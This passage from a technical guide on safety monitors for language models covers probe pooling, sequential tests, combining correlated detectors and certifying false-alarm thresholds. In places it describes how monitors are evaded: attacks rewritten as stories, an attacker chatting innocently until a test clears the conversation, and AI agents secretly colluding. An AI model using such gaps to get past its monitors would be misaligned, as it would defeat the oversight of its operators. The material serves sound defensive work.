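| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear, EMA | 13.5% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| MultiMax in both | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means in both | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Rolling means in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Design found by automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
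| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

(All but the linear probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, and the rolling means use attention weights within each window of ten tokens.)

The results follow the pattern of the small example. Averaging over the whole prompt missed 229 of the 231 long attacks, and attention weighting missed 203. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but at the threshold they used, this attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts. The rules based on a maximum caught nearly every attack, but some also flagged many harmless prompts. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. More heads mean more maxima and more chances of a false alarm, although results for these probes also varied a lot with the random seed.

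Taking the maximum of short averages worked much better. So did training attention on long prompts, which suggests that attention weighting isn't a bad rule in itself. Plain attention did as well as any other design on public datasets where the training and test data were alike. An operator with enough long training data might not need a new pooling rule. A separate threshold for long prompts might also have caught some of what the attention probe missed.

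We can't tell from the experiment which of the leading designs is best. When the researchers resampled their 100 seeds for each design, the rolling-means probe beat the one from the automated search 51% of the time. Its false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long prompts is 64 times the running example's limit.

Good pooling left other problems unsolved. The selected probe, which used rolling means, flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. Replacing rolling means with MultiMax after training cut the probe's misses on attacks rewritten as stories from 42% to 23%, but nearly doubled false alarms on short security questions, to 12.8%. Kramár and colleagues tested only complete prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe could stop an answer partway through.

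### Deciding while the model is writing

If reviewers read flagged conversations the next day, the monitor can wait until each conversation ends and pool all the scores from it. A monitor that blocks harmful answers has to decide sooner, because every token it waits for reaches the user. But each token is another chance for a false alarm, and one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

Developers usually label whole conversations, which complicates training because a harmful answer may begin with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the score for those words towards 0.5. To avoid this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* weights each position by the exponential of its score. Low-scoring positions then hardly count, so the probe can give the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation a low score with little penalty, while a confident alarm in a benign conversation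 is heavily penalised. The probe also averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens during training. In use, it replaces this average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number.

Sequential tests offer a more formal way to accumulate evidence. Abraham Wald's test, from the 1940s, multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the scores seen so far:

$$M_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{p_1(s_j)}{p_0(s_j)}$$

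Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities of a score in harmful and benign text. The formula assumes independent scores. If the operator wants an FPR of *a* and a miss rate of *b*, the test raises an alarm when *M<sub>t</sub>* reaches about (1 − *b*)/*a* and classifies the text as benign when *M<sub>t</sub>* falls to about *b*/(1 − *a*). For the running example, these limits are about 4,200 and 0.2.

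The lower limit is dangerous for a safety monitor, since an attacker could chat innocently until the test cleared the conversation. Sadhuka and colleagues keep only the upper limit and set it at 1/*a*, or about 5,200 here. In benign text, the expected value of *M<sub>t</sub>* stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 5,200 is at most 1 in 5,200. This holds no matter how often the monitor checks, which removes the compounding problem. But the bound requires the true likelihood ratios. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate theirs, so in practice they set the threshold from recorded maxima.

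Wald's test also assumes that a text is harmful or benign from its first token. Suppose a harmful token adds 0.5 to the logarithm of *M<sub>t</sub>* on average and a benign one subtracts 0.5. An attack at the start of the text would raise an alarm after about 17 tokens. After 1,000 benign tokens, the logarithm would be around −500, and an attack starting there would need more than 1,000 tokens to raise an alarm.

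The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(s_t)}{p_0(s_t)}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), setting *h* to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ benign tokens before a false alarm. This guarantee is weaker than Wald's, because a CUSUM will raise a false alarm if benign text goes on long enough. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that resetting at zero breaks the guarantee of the raw test, so developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on real data.

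To keep false alarms to 0.0192% of 2,000-token conversations, γ has to be about 10 million, which makes *h* about 16.2. If each harmful token adds 0.5, the alarm comes after about 32 tokens. Allowing ten times as many false alarms would lower *h* by 2.3 and trigger the alarm only about five tokens sooner. In theory, a very strict FPR therefore causes little delay, as long as the harmful passage is long enough for the evidence to build up.

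Itkin's measurements are less encouraging. The made-up statements to be detected lasted about 11 tokens on average, and the detectors used features of the text and the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 100,000 times the rate the running example allows, the fastest detector took 11.5 tokens to raise an alarm and caught only 24% of the cases. Its theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A detector that judged each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. Compared with a simple linear detector, a better score for each token shortened the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding CUSUM shortened it by another four to five.

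Results differ on whether sequential tests beat a single threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their sequential test caught more failed runs, and stopped them earlier, than a threshold on the raw score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two versions of that test with a single threshold on maths solutions and harmful conversations. The single threshold was competitive and raised its alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong solution, but the sequential tests caught more of the wrong solutions. Delay figures average only over the cases a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

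The quality of the score made a larger difference. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of wrong solutions with an external checking model, but around 50% with the writing model's own token probabilities. Token probabilities are a cruder internal signal than a trained probe, so a probe might do better. Both this result and Itkin's are reasons for an operator to improve the score before trying a more elaborate stopping rule.

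## Combining several signals

Combining several signals can also improve the score. In the running example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 11 of the 100 harmful conversations a day. The operator could add probes at other layers, probes trained on other data, or a text classifier. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the signals make the same mistakes.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose two monitors score every conversation. Divide the possible pairs of scores into small cells, each containing some share of the harmful conversations and some share of the benign ones. The operator can flag cells that together contain up to 0.0192% of the benign conversations. To catch the most harmful conversations, it should flag cells in order of the ratio of harmful share to benign share, highest first, until it reaches that limit. Replacing any flagged cell with cells lower in the order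 would catch fewer harmful conversations for the same number of false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, in general, no rule has a higher TPR at a given FPR than a threshold on this ratio, called the likelihood ratio.

If the signals are independent within each class (among harmful conversations, and separately among benign ones), their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add up:

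$$\ln\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_1(s_i)}{p_0(s_i)}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score from signal *i*, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are its probabilities among harmful and benign conversations. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $1,300, the cost rule is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 384. A probe score with a ratio of 20 and a text-classifier score with a ratio of 30 are each too low to raise an alarm alone, but their product, 600, is high enough. If the second signal were a copy of the first, multiplying two ratios of 20 would give 400 and raise an alarm, even though the combined evidence has a ratio of only 20.

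Developers can often add scores directly. If a probe is well calibrated on its training mix, its logit (the score before conversion to a probability) is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant.

Neyman and Pearson's result assumes that the operator knows what harmful scores look like, which is hard to know when there are many kinds of harm. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, where they ran a probe on each of several AI agents to detect whether some were secretly colluding, without knowing which. An operator can average the likelihood ratios over all possible groups of colluders, or take the largest ratio, but neither method is best in general. In their tests, no way of combining the probes did best on every task.

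### What correlation does to the gain

Take *n* equally good signals, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them within each class. Averaging their scores leaves the distance between the humps unchanged, but multiplies the variance by (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. So the combined d′ is

$$d'_n = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

A single signal with an AUROC of 0.95 has a d′ of 2.33. Four independent ones reach 4.66, which is more than the 4.39 that the target requires. With a ρ of 0.5, four reach only 2.95. As *n* grows, the gain approaches 1/√ρ, so no number of such signals gets past 3.29. At the running example's FPR, the harmful conversations caught per day would be:

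| ρ | 1 signal | 2 signals | 4 signals | 10 signals | Unlimited signals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 11 | 40 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 34 | 70 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 29 | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 34 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

Signals this good can reach the target only if ρ, the share of the variance that they have in common, is below about 0.28. This limit exists because averaging doesn't remove shared variance, however many signals the operator uses. Averaging detectors doesn't remove population error for the same reason.

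Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this problem for estimates from several sources, such as experts. They showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on this number can be surprisingly low. The equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is the square of the gain in d′. Four signals with a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

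Real signals are rarely equally good or equally correlated. If δ is the list of their d′ values and Σ is the matrix of their correlations, the best weighted sum has

$$d'^2 = \delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of separation that allows for correlation. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses it to explain Clemen and Winkler's result. For two signals, it becomes

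$$d'^2 = \frac{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2 - 2\rho\, d_1' d_2'}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the first signal has a d′ of 2.33 and ρ is 0.6. Adding a second signal with a d′ of 1.4, which is an AUROC of 0.84, doesn't improve detection. But adding one with a d′ of 0, which can't detect harm on its own, raises the combined d′ to 2.91 and the catch from 11 to 26. This second signal might measure how technical a conversation is. If technical language raises the first score in both harmful and harmless conversations, the operator can remove some of that noise by subtracting 0.6 times the second score. So an operator who picks signals only by their individual AUROCs may pick the wrong ones.

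Correlation also affects where the threshold should be set. If an operator averages four signals and sets the threshold as though they were independent, but ρ is actually 0.5, the monitor raises about 124,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,920. The operator therefore needs to set the threshold from the combined scores of real benign conversations.

### Voting and other simple rules

Many systems combine yes-or-no alarms instead of scores. For two monitors that flag shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of some group of conversations, the share that both flag is

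$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho_{\text{alarm}}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ<sub>alarm</sub> is the correlation between the alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same formula for the chance that an attack gets past two safeguards.

Suppose two monitors each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. If they are independent and both must raise an alarm, the TPR falls to 64% and the FPR to 0.01%, or 1,000 false alarms a day. If their alarms have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes, the TPR is 72%, but the FPR is 0.505%, or about 50,000 false alarms a day. If one alarm is enough, the same correlation lowers the TPR from 96% to 88% and the FPR from 1.99% to 1.5%. Correlation therefore makes a second monitor much less useful for screening out false alarms and less useful for catching what the first one missed.

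For a fair comparison, each rule should have the same overall FPR. The table below gives the harmful conversations caught per day by four signals with a d′ of 2.33, with thresholds that keep the overall FPR at 0.0192%:

| Rule | Independent signals | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any signal raises an alarm | 21 | 17 |
| At least two do | 56 | 23 |
| At least three do | 66 | 24 |
| All four do | 58 | 22 |
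| Threshold on the sum of scores | 87 | 27 |

Voting does worse than summing because it discards how far each score is above or below its threshold. But when the signals are strongly correlated, the choice of rule hardly matters because each extra signal adds little evidence.

The any-alarm rule does badly here because, with independent signals, each one is allowed to flag only about 1 in 21,000 benign conversations. It does much better when the signals detect different things. Suppose each of the four has a d′ of 4.39 for one kind of attack and 0 for the others. The any-alarm rule then catches 69 harmful conversations, while the sum catches 9, because the three uninformative scores add noise that obscures the useful one. An operator who uses Natarajan and colleagues' specialised deception probes should probably not simply add their scores together.

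A developer can also train a second classifier to choose the weights. A plain weighted sum is the best rule only if the signals are normally distributed and have the same variances and correlations in both classes. Otherwise the best rule may include products of scores. Oldfield and colleagues' dynamic probe includes such products, and on some models it improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompts. But estimating each additional weight requires data, and harmful examples are usually scarce. Equal weights are a reasonable choice if the signals are about equally good.

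### Failures with a common cause

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. This depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to each other, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

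Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. For monitors, the training labels play the role of the specification. If the labels mark every question about exploits as harmful, every probe trained on them is likely to make the same mistake, whatever its layer or seed.

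Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one, so the independence formula would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Safety engineers allow for this with a common-cause factor, β, the share of a component's failures that hit its backup at the same time. The valve assembly in the earlier shutdown system had a failure probability of 0.0092. Two such assemblies would both fail about once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent. If a shared air supply or maintenance technician made β 10%, both would fail about once in 1,000 demands, and adding a third identical assembly would hardly help.

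The same calculation works for false alarms. If two monitors each have an FPR of 1% and the system requires both alarms, a β of 10% gives an overall FPR of about 0.11%, or 11,000 false alarms a day. The overall FPR stays within the limit of 0.0192% only if fewer than 1 in 100 of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other, which is a very strict requirement for two monitors that read the same conversation.

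Giving the monitors different evidence may therefore help more than adding monitors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found this with language models that checked payments against different records. Requiring approvals based on at least two records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

### How correlated the signals are

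Probes trained on different samples can have very different weights. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 examples and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes complement each other, but probes with different weights can still produce nearly the same scores.

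*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found that models trained with different seeds to predict brain activity had almost unrelated changes to their weights (cosine similarity 0.026), but the resulting changes in their predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Changing the underlying model or the way of reading it helped more than averaging over seeds, which gained almost nothing. If the errors of probes with different seeds also had a correlation of 0.934, averaging any number of them would raise the catch in the running example only from 11 to about 13. To judge whether combining probes will help, a developer should therefore compare their scores rather than their weights.

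**Layers.** Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the open model Vicuna 7B, including linear probes at an early and a middle layer. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through. The results for the two probes had a correlation of 0.646, the highest of the 21 pairs of safeguards. But when they attacked the model twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.620, because some requests were easier to get the model to answer. After they controlled for this, the correlation between the two probes fell to 0.268.

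The lower figure better indicates whether the two probes work alike. The higher one is more relevant to an operator's budget, because joint misses count against the budget even when a difficult request causes them. Neither is quite the ρ in the formula, since each safeguard faced prompts written to defeat it rather than a shared set.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the safeguards on 800 shared prompts. The early-layer probe blocked none of them and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. At those thresholds, their failures were correlated mostly because neither probe blocked many prompts. They recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, to show whether a safeguard changes anything.

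**Probes and text classifiers.** In the same experiment, the correlation between each probe and a text classifier was only about 0.06. This is weak evidence for combining them, because the classifier stopped nearly every attack and so had almost no misses to compare with the probes' misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides better evidence from about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The rank correlation between the scores of a probe and a text classifier was lower than between those of two text classifiers. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference is probably due to the probe reading internal signals instead of text. Patel and Wang's earlier finding of uncorrelated errors is consistent with this result.

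**Several language models.** Text classifiers tend to share errors even when different companies built them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges of the quality of AI answers had a correlation of 0.206 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled shopping products, had error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a second prompt for the same model is a poor substitute for a different model.

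These correlations are between right-or-wrong answers, so they understate the correlation between the underlying scores. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.58 and the threshold is in the middle, their yes-or-no answers have a correlation of 0.39.

### What combining has achieved

The strongest result for a safety monitor comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic took a weighted average of the raw scores from a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, then scaled the result to between 0 and 1. With thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the combination stopped substantially more attacks than either part alone. Combining two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement and took more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are, but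 equal weights were close to the best, so this probably didn't matter much. The version they tried on live traffic weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

The probe already combines signals, since it reads every layer of the model at once. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and versions that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Different layers must therefore carry some separate information, although a single probe trained on all of them can learn to weigh them in ways that averaging several finished probes can't.

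Tillman and Mossing got a less encouraging result. Their probe reads GPT-4o's activation just before the model answers a question about the text. They trained a small classifier on the probe's score and the model's own preference for "yes" over "no", and it did about as well as the better of the two signals. Adding the question to probes on sparse-autoencoder features didn't help much either. The results probably differ because both of OpenAI's signals came from the same model at the same moment, whereas Anthropic's came from two models.

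Combining signals can also make results worse. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) averaged every pair of 12 text classifiers. The average beat the member that had scored better on validation data in 43 of 66 pairs, but the improvement was statistically clear in only 15. In three pairs, the average was clearly worse. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a more elaborate standard method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

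False alarms are another problem for any-alarm stacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. That number would have been 81 if the safeguards' mistakes had been independent, so the overlap between them reduced the total. But with all seven running together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused separately. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects the others. Monitors that only read activations shouldn't interfere with each other in this way.

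The same stack was also weaker against attacks than separate tests of its parts had predicted. The text classifier provided nearly all the protection. Without it, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with the predicted 47%. The best of the six let through 65% on its own. The two probes together let through 75%, no better than the 73% for the better probe alone. An operator therefore has to test the combined monitor against people trying to get past all of it.

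### Estimating ρ from few harmful examples

The correlation between signals is fairly easy to measure among benign conversations, because the operator has millions of them, but much harder to measure among harmful ones. If 40 harmful examples give a ρ of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.56. Four or five signals with a d′ of 2.33 would meet the target at the low end of that interval, but no number of them would at the high end. Even with 400 examples, the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.39, which includes the critical value of 0.28.

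The operator can get more data by pooling benign and harmful cases, but should first subtract each class's average score from each signal. Otherwise the estimated correlation between the signals' errors will be wrong, because two signals that both detect harm score higher on harmful cases than on benign ones even if their errors are unrelated. With equal numbers of each class, two signals with independent errors and a d′ of 2.33 each would appear to have a correlation of 0.58.

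Several things can make a small harmful sample go further:

- Start from the benign correlation and move towards the harmful estimate only as far as the number of examples justifies.
- Add attacks written by testers, but calculate ρ separately for each kind of attack as well as overall, in case one easy kind raises every score.
- Plan with a value near the upper end of the confidence interval, because underestimating ρ leads to missed attacks.
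- Measure the combined monitor's TPR directly on examples that played no part in training or choosing weights. With 40 examples the answer will be rough, but it doesn't depend on ρ or on normal distributions.

Even a good estimate of the average correlation between signals can be badly misleading. Suppose four signals are independent on ordinary benign traffic, but 2,000 of the 10 million benign conversations contain exploit code from a textbook, and all four signals are five standard deviations higher on those conversations. The correlation across all benign traffic is 0.005, too small to detect in a sample of 10,000. Yet nearly all of the 2,000 conversations raise a false alarm, which exceeds the budget of 1,920 false alarms.

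The operator therefore needs to look at the highest scores. It can run two signals on a million benign conversations, list the 192 with the highest scores on each, and count how many appear on both lists. If the signals are independent, the lists will almost never have a conversation in common. If the scores are normally distributed with a ρ of 0.5, the lists will share about six. If they share 60, the signals have a common cause of false alarms that the average correlation doesn't show, and reading those 60 conversations will probably identify it.

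For harmful conversations, the lowest scores matter most. If no signal can detect a certain kind of attack, such as requests rewritten as stories, those attacks get through even if the signals are independent on all other attacks. A list of the known attacks that every signal missed is a better guide to which signal to add next than another estimate of ρ.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures are too rare to observe. An operator can more easily check whether two monitors raise the same false alarms, because false alarms are more common. If one monitor raises 300 false alarms and the other flags none of the same conversations, the shared fraction is probably below 1%. At an FPR of 1%, collecting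 300 false alarms takes about 30,000 benign conversations. The objection still largely applies to harmful conversations, because there may never be enough real attacks to show that several monitors miss different ones.

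## Setting a threshold and certifying its false-alarm rate

Benign conversations are plentiful, so an operator can choose a threshold and state, with a known level of confidence, that the true FPR is below the limit. The method works for any kind of score and doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed.

### Choosing a threshold by rank

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, worked out the procedure for classifiers in general, following Neyman and Pearson in seeking the highest TPR at a given FPR. For a monitor, the steps are:

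1. Finish the monitor. Its weights, layer and pooling rule must not change afterwards.
2. Hold back *m* benign alarm units that played no part in training, drawn at random from the traffic the monitor will face. They must be independent, so it is safer to take one conversation per user than twenty from the same user.
3. Compute each unit's pooled score (for a task with several attempts, the highest of their scores) and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
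4. Use the *r*-th highest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it.

To choose *r*, the operator needs the highest acceptable FPR, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ, which is 5% for 95% confidence. Let *t* be the score that a share α of all benign conversations exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below *t*, which happens only if fewer than *r* of the held-back conversations scored above *t*. Each one does so with probability α, so

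$$\Pr(\text{true FPR} > \alpha) \le \sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

The operator picks the largest *r* that keeps this sum at or below δ, because a larger *r* lowers the threshold and so catches more attacks. For any rank, the FPR at which the sum equals δ is an upper confidence bound. For example, with 69 units and the highest score as the threshold, the 95% upper bound is 4.2%.

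A threshold that 5% of the held-back scores exceed can have a true FPR above 5%. Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation did no better.

The rule about scores "strictly above" the threshold matters when many conversations have the same score, perhaps because the monitor rounds to two decimal places. Gao shows that with this rule, ties make the bound more conservative than necessary but don't invalidate it.

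### How many benign conversations this takes

The most cautious choice is *r* = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score, so that no held-back unit is above it. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the minimum sample:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Certifying an FPR of 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 units, and certifying 10% takes 29. (Tong and colleagues' paper gives 45 for 10%, but it swaps two of its examples.) The running example's limit of 0.0192% takes about 15,600. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that only to about 24,000, whereas halving the FPR doubles it.

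The minimum sample is enough to certify a threshold, but the threshold will usually be stricter than it needs to be. These are the results to expect for the running example, assuming the normal model and a d′ of 4.39:

| Benign conversations held back | Threshold | Average true FPR | Harmful conversations caught per day |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 15,602 | Highest score | 0.006% | 66 |
| 100,000 | 12th highest | 0.012% | 76 |
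| 1,000,000 | About 170th highest | 0.017% | 79 |

With the minimum sample, the operator makes 14 fewer catches a day because the threshold is uncertain. A sample of a million conversations would recover nearly all of them. That is only a tenth of a day's traffic, although it would be better to spread the sample over several weeks.

Public test sets are far smaller. Even if a monitor flagged none of the roughly 3,200 low-stakes conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 0.094%, about five times the limit.

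The guarantee also covers only one monitor, one threshold and the average over all benign traffic. An operator that certifies ten probes at 95% confidence each has up to a 50% chance that at least one exceeds the limit. Being 95% confident in all ten requires setting δ to 0.5% for each probe, which raises the minimum to about 27,600 conversations. Certifying the same limit for a particular group, such as French speakers or penetration testers, requires at least 15,600 conversations from that group.

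### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that needs only a third as much data but offers a weaker guarantee. If *A* is the number of held-back benign units above a threshold, the operator picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{A+1}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

If the new and held-back benign conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the *m* held-back ones. If there are no ties, the chance that it scores above the (*A* + 1)-th highest held-back score is therefore (*A* + 1)/(*m* + 1). Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence.

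Even with no false alarms in the sample, the rule needs at least 1/α − 1 units, which is about 5,200 for the running example and 99 for an FPR of 1%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, includes a case with a 1% target and only 50 calibration engines. The threshold was infinite, so the monitor never triggered.

The guarantee is weaker because it limits the FPR only on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With 5,208 conversations and the highest score as the threshold, there is a 37% chance that the true FPR exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same kind of variation when they set a threshold for scans of gut polyps that should miss at most 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.9% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many splits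 missed more than 10%.

The method also works with losses that vary by degree, not just yes-or-no alarms. For example, an operator could limit the average share of a user's conversations that the monitor wrongly blocks. But the loss must never increase as the threshold rises, so the method can't directly guarantee precision, which can move in either direction.

Schirmer and colleagues used this rule to set the single threshold in their tests of real-time monitoring. They counted a false alarm whenever any step of a safe answer crossed the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole answer however many times the monitor checks it. They also tried a high-confidence version, which limits the FPR for all but a share δ of possible samples. Both versions kept false alarms within their targets. The version that controls only the average caught more wrong solutions, as expected with a less cautious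 threshold. The lowest target tested was 5%, which is 260 times the running example's limit.

For the running example, the rank rule seems the better choice. The operator will use one threshold for weeks or months, so if its FPR is too high, it doesn't help that other samples would have given a lower one. Extra benign conversations are also easy to collect. Conformal risk control makes more sense when data are scarce, or when the operator resets the threshold often enough for the errors to average out.

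Schirmer and colleagues point out that the same method can limit misses, using harmful examples instead of benign ones. Certifying a TPR of at least 80% with 95% confidence takes 14 harmful examples if the monitor catches them all, or 100 if it misses 13. The operator then needs a threshold low enough to meet the TPR target and high enough to stay within the FPR limit, and a weak monitor may not have one. The guarantee also assumes that future attacks resemble the examples. This is much riskier than assuming the same of benign traffic, because attackers can change their methods to get past the monitor.

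### Harmful conversations in the benign set

Both rules treat every held-back conversation as benign. If a share ε of them is actually harmful, and the monitor catches those at its usual rate, then

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-\varepsilon)\times\text{FPR} + \varepsilon\times\text{TPR}$$

The table shows what an operator would measure if the true FPR were 0.02% and the TPR 80%. The last column shows how many attacks the monitor would catch if the operator raised the threshold until the measured FPR met the limit of 0.0192%.

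| Share of the "benign" set that is harmful | Measured FPR | Harmful conversations caught per day after raising the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.020% | 80 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.021% | 80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.028% | 76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 19 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.82% | 2 |

The base rate in the running example is 1 in 100,000, so the operator could calibrate on a random sample of ordinary traffic without labelling any of it. Hand-labelled test sets may contain a much larger share of wrongly labelled examples. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected its safety classifier's errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or wrong labels, so the classifier's true FPR was lower than the scores indicated. Developers may judge their own classifier generously, but *CourtGuard* (2026) also found wrong labels. Annotators had missed violations in one dataset when the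 user posed as a professional, and in another they had marked harmless answers as unsafe because the topic was sensitive.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, found that when some harmful examples are labeled benign, the rank rule keeps the true FPR below the limit but the monitor catches far less than it could. In one of their examples, benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If 15% of the supposedly benign set is harmful, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5% is about 2.5 instead of 1.6. The true FPR is then 0.6%, and the TPR falls from 64% to 30%.

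They correct for the wrong labels by estimating how much these add to the measured FPR and subtracting it. The operator has to supply a value for ε that is certain not to be too high, because subtracting too much would break the guarantee. Even estimates of ε that were correct on average did not meet this requirement. The running example's FPR limit of 0.02% leaves very little room for error. Mistaking an ε of 0.05% for 0.06% changes the correction by 0.008 percentage points, about 40% of that limit.

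Reading the suspicious conversations is safer than deleting them unread. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, had annotators check only the 50 highest-scoring calibration items and remove the ones that didn't belong. They tested this on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%. When 3% of the calibration set was contaminated, calibrating on a clean set instead would have increased detections by 55%, and checking 50 items increased them by 52%. Labelling 50 items at random was useless, because 50 clean items are too few for a 1% target. Deleting the highest-scoring items without checking them also removed benign ones, which raised the FPR to 2.7%.

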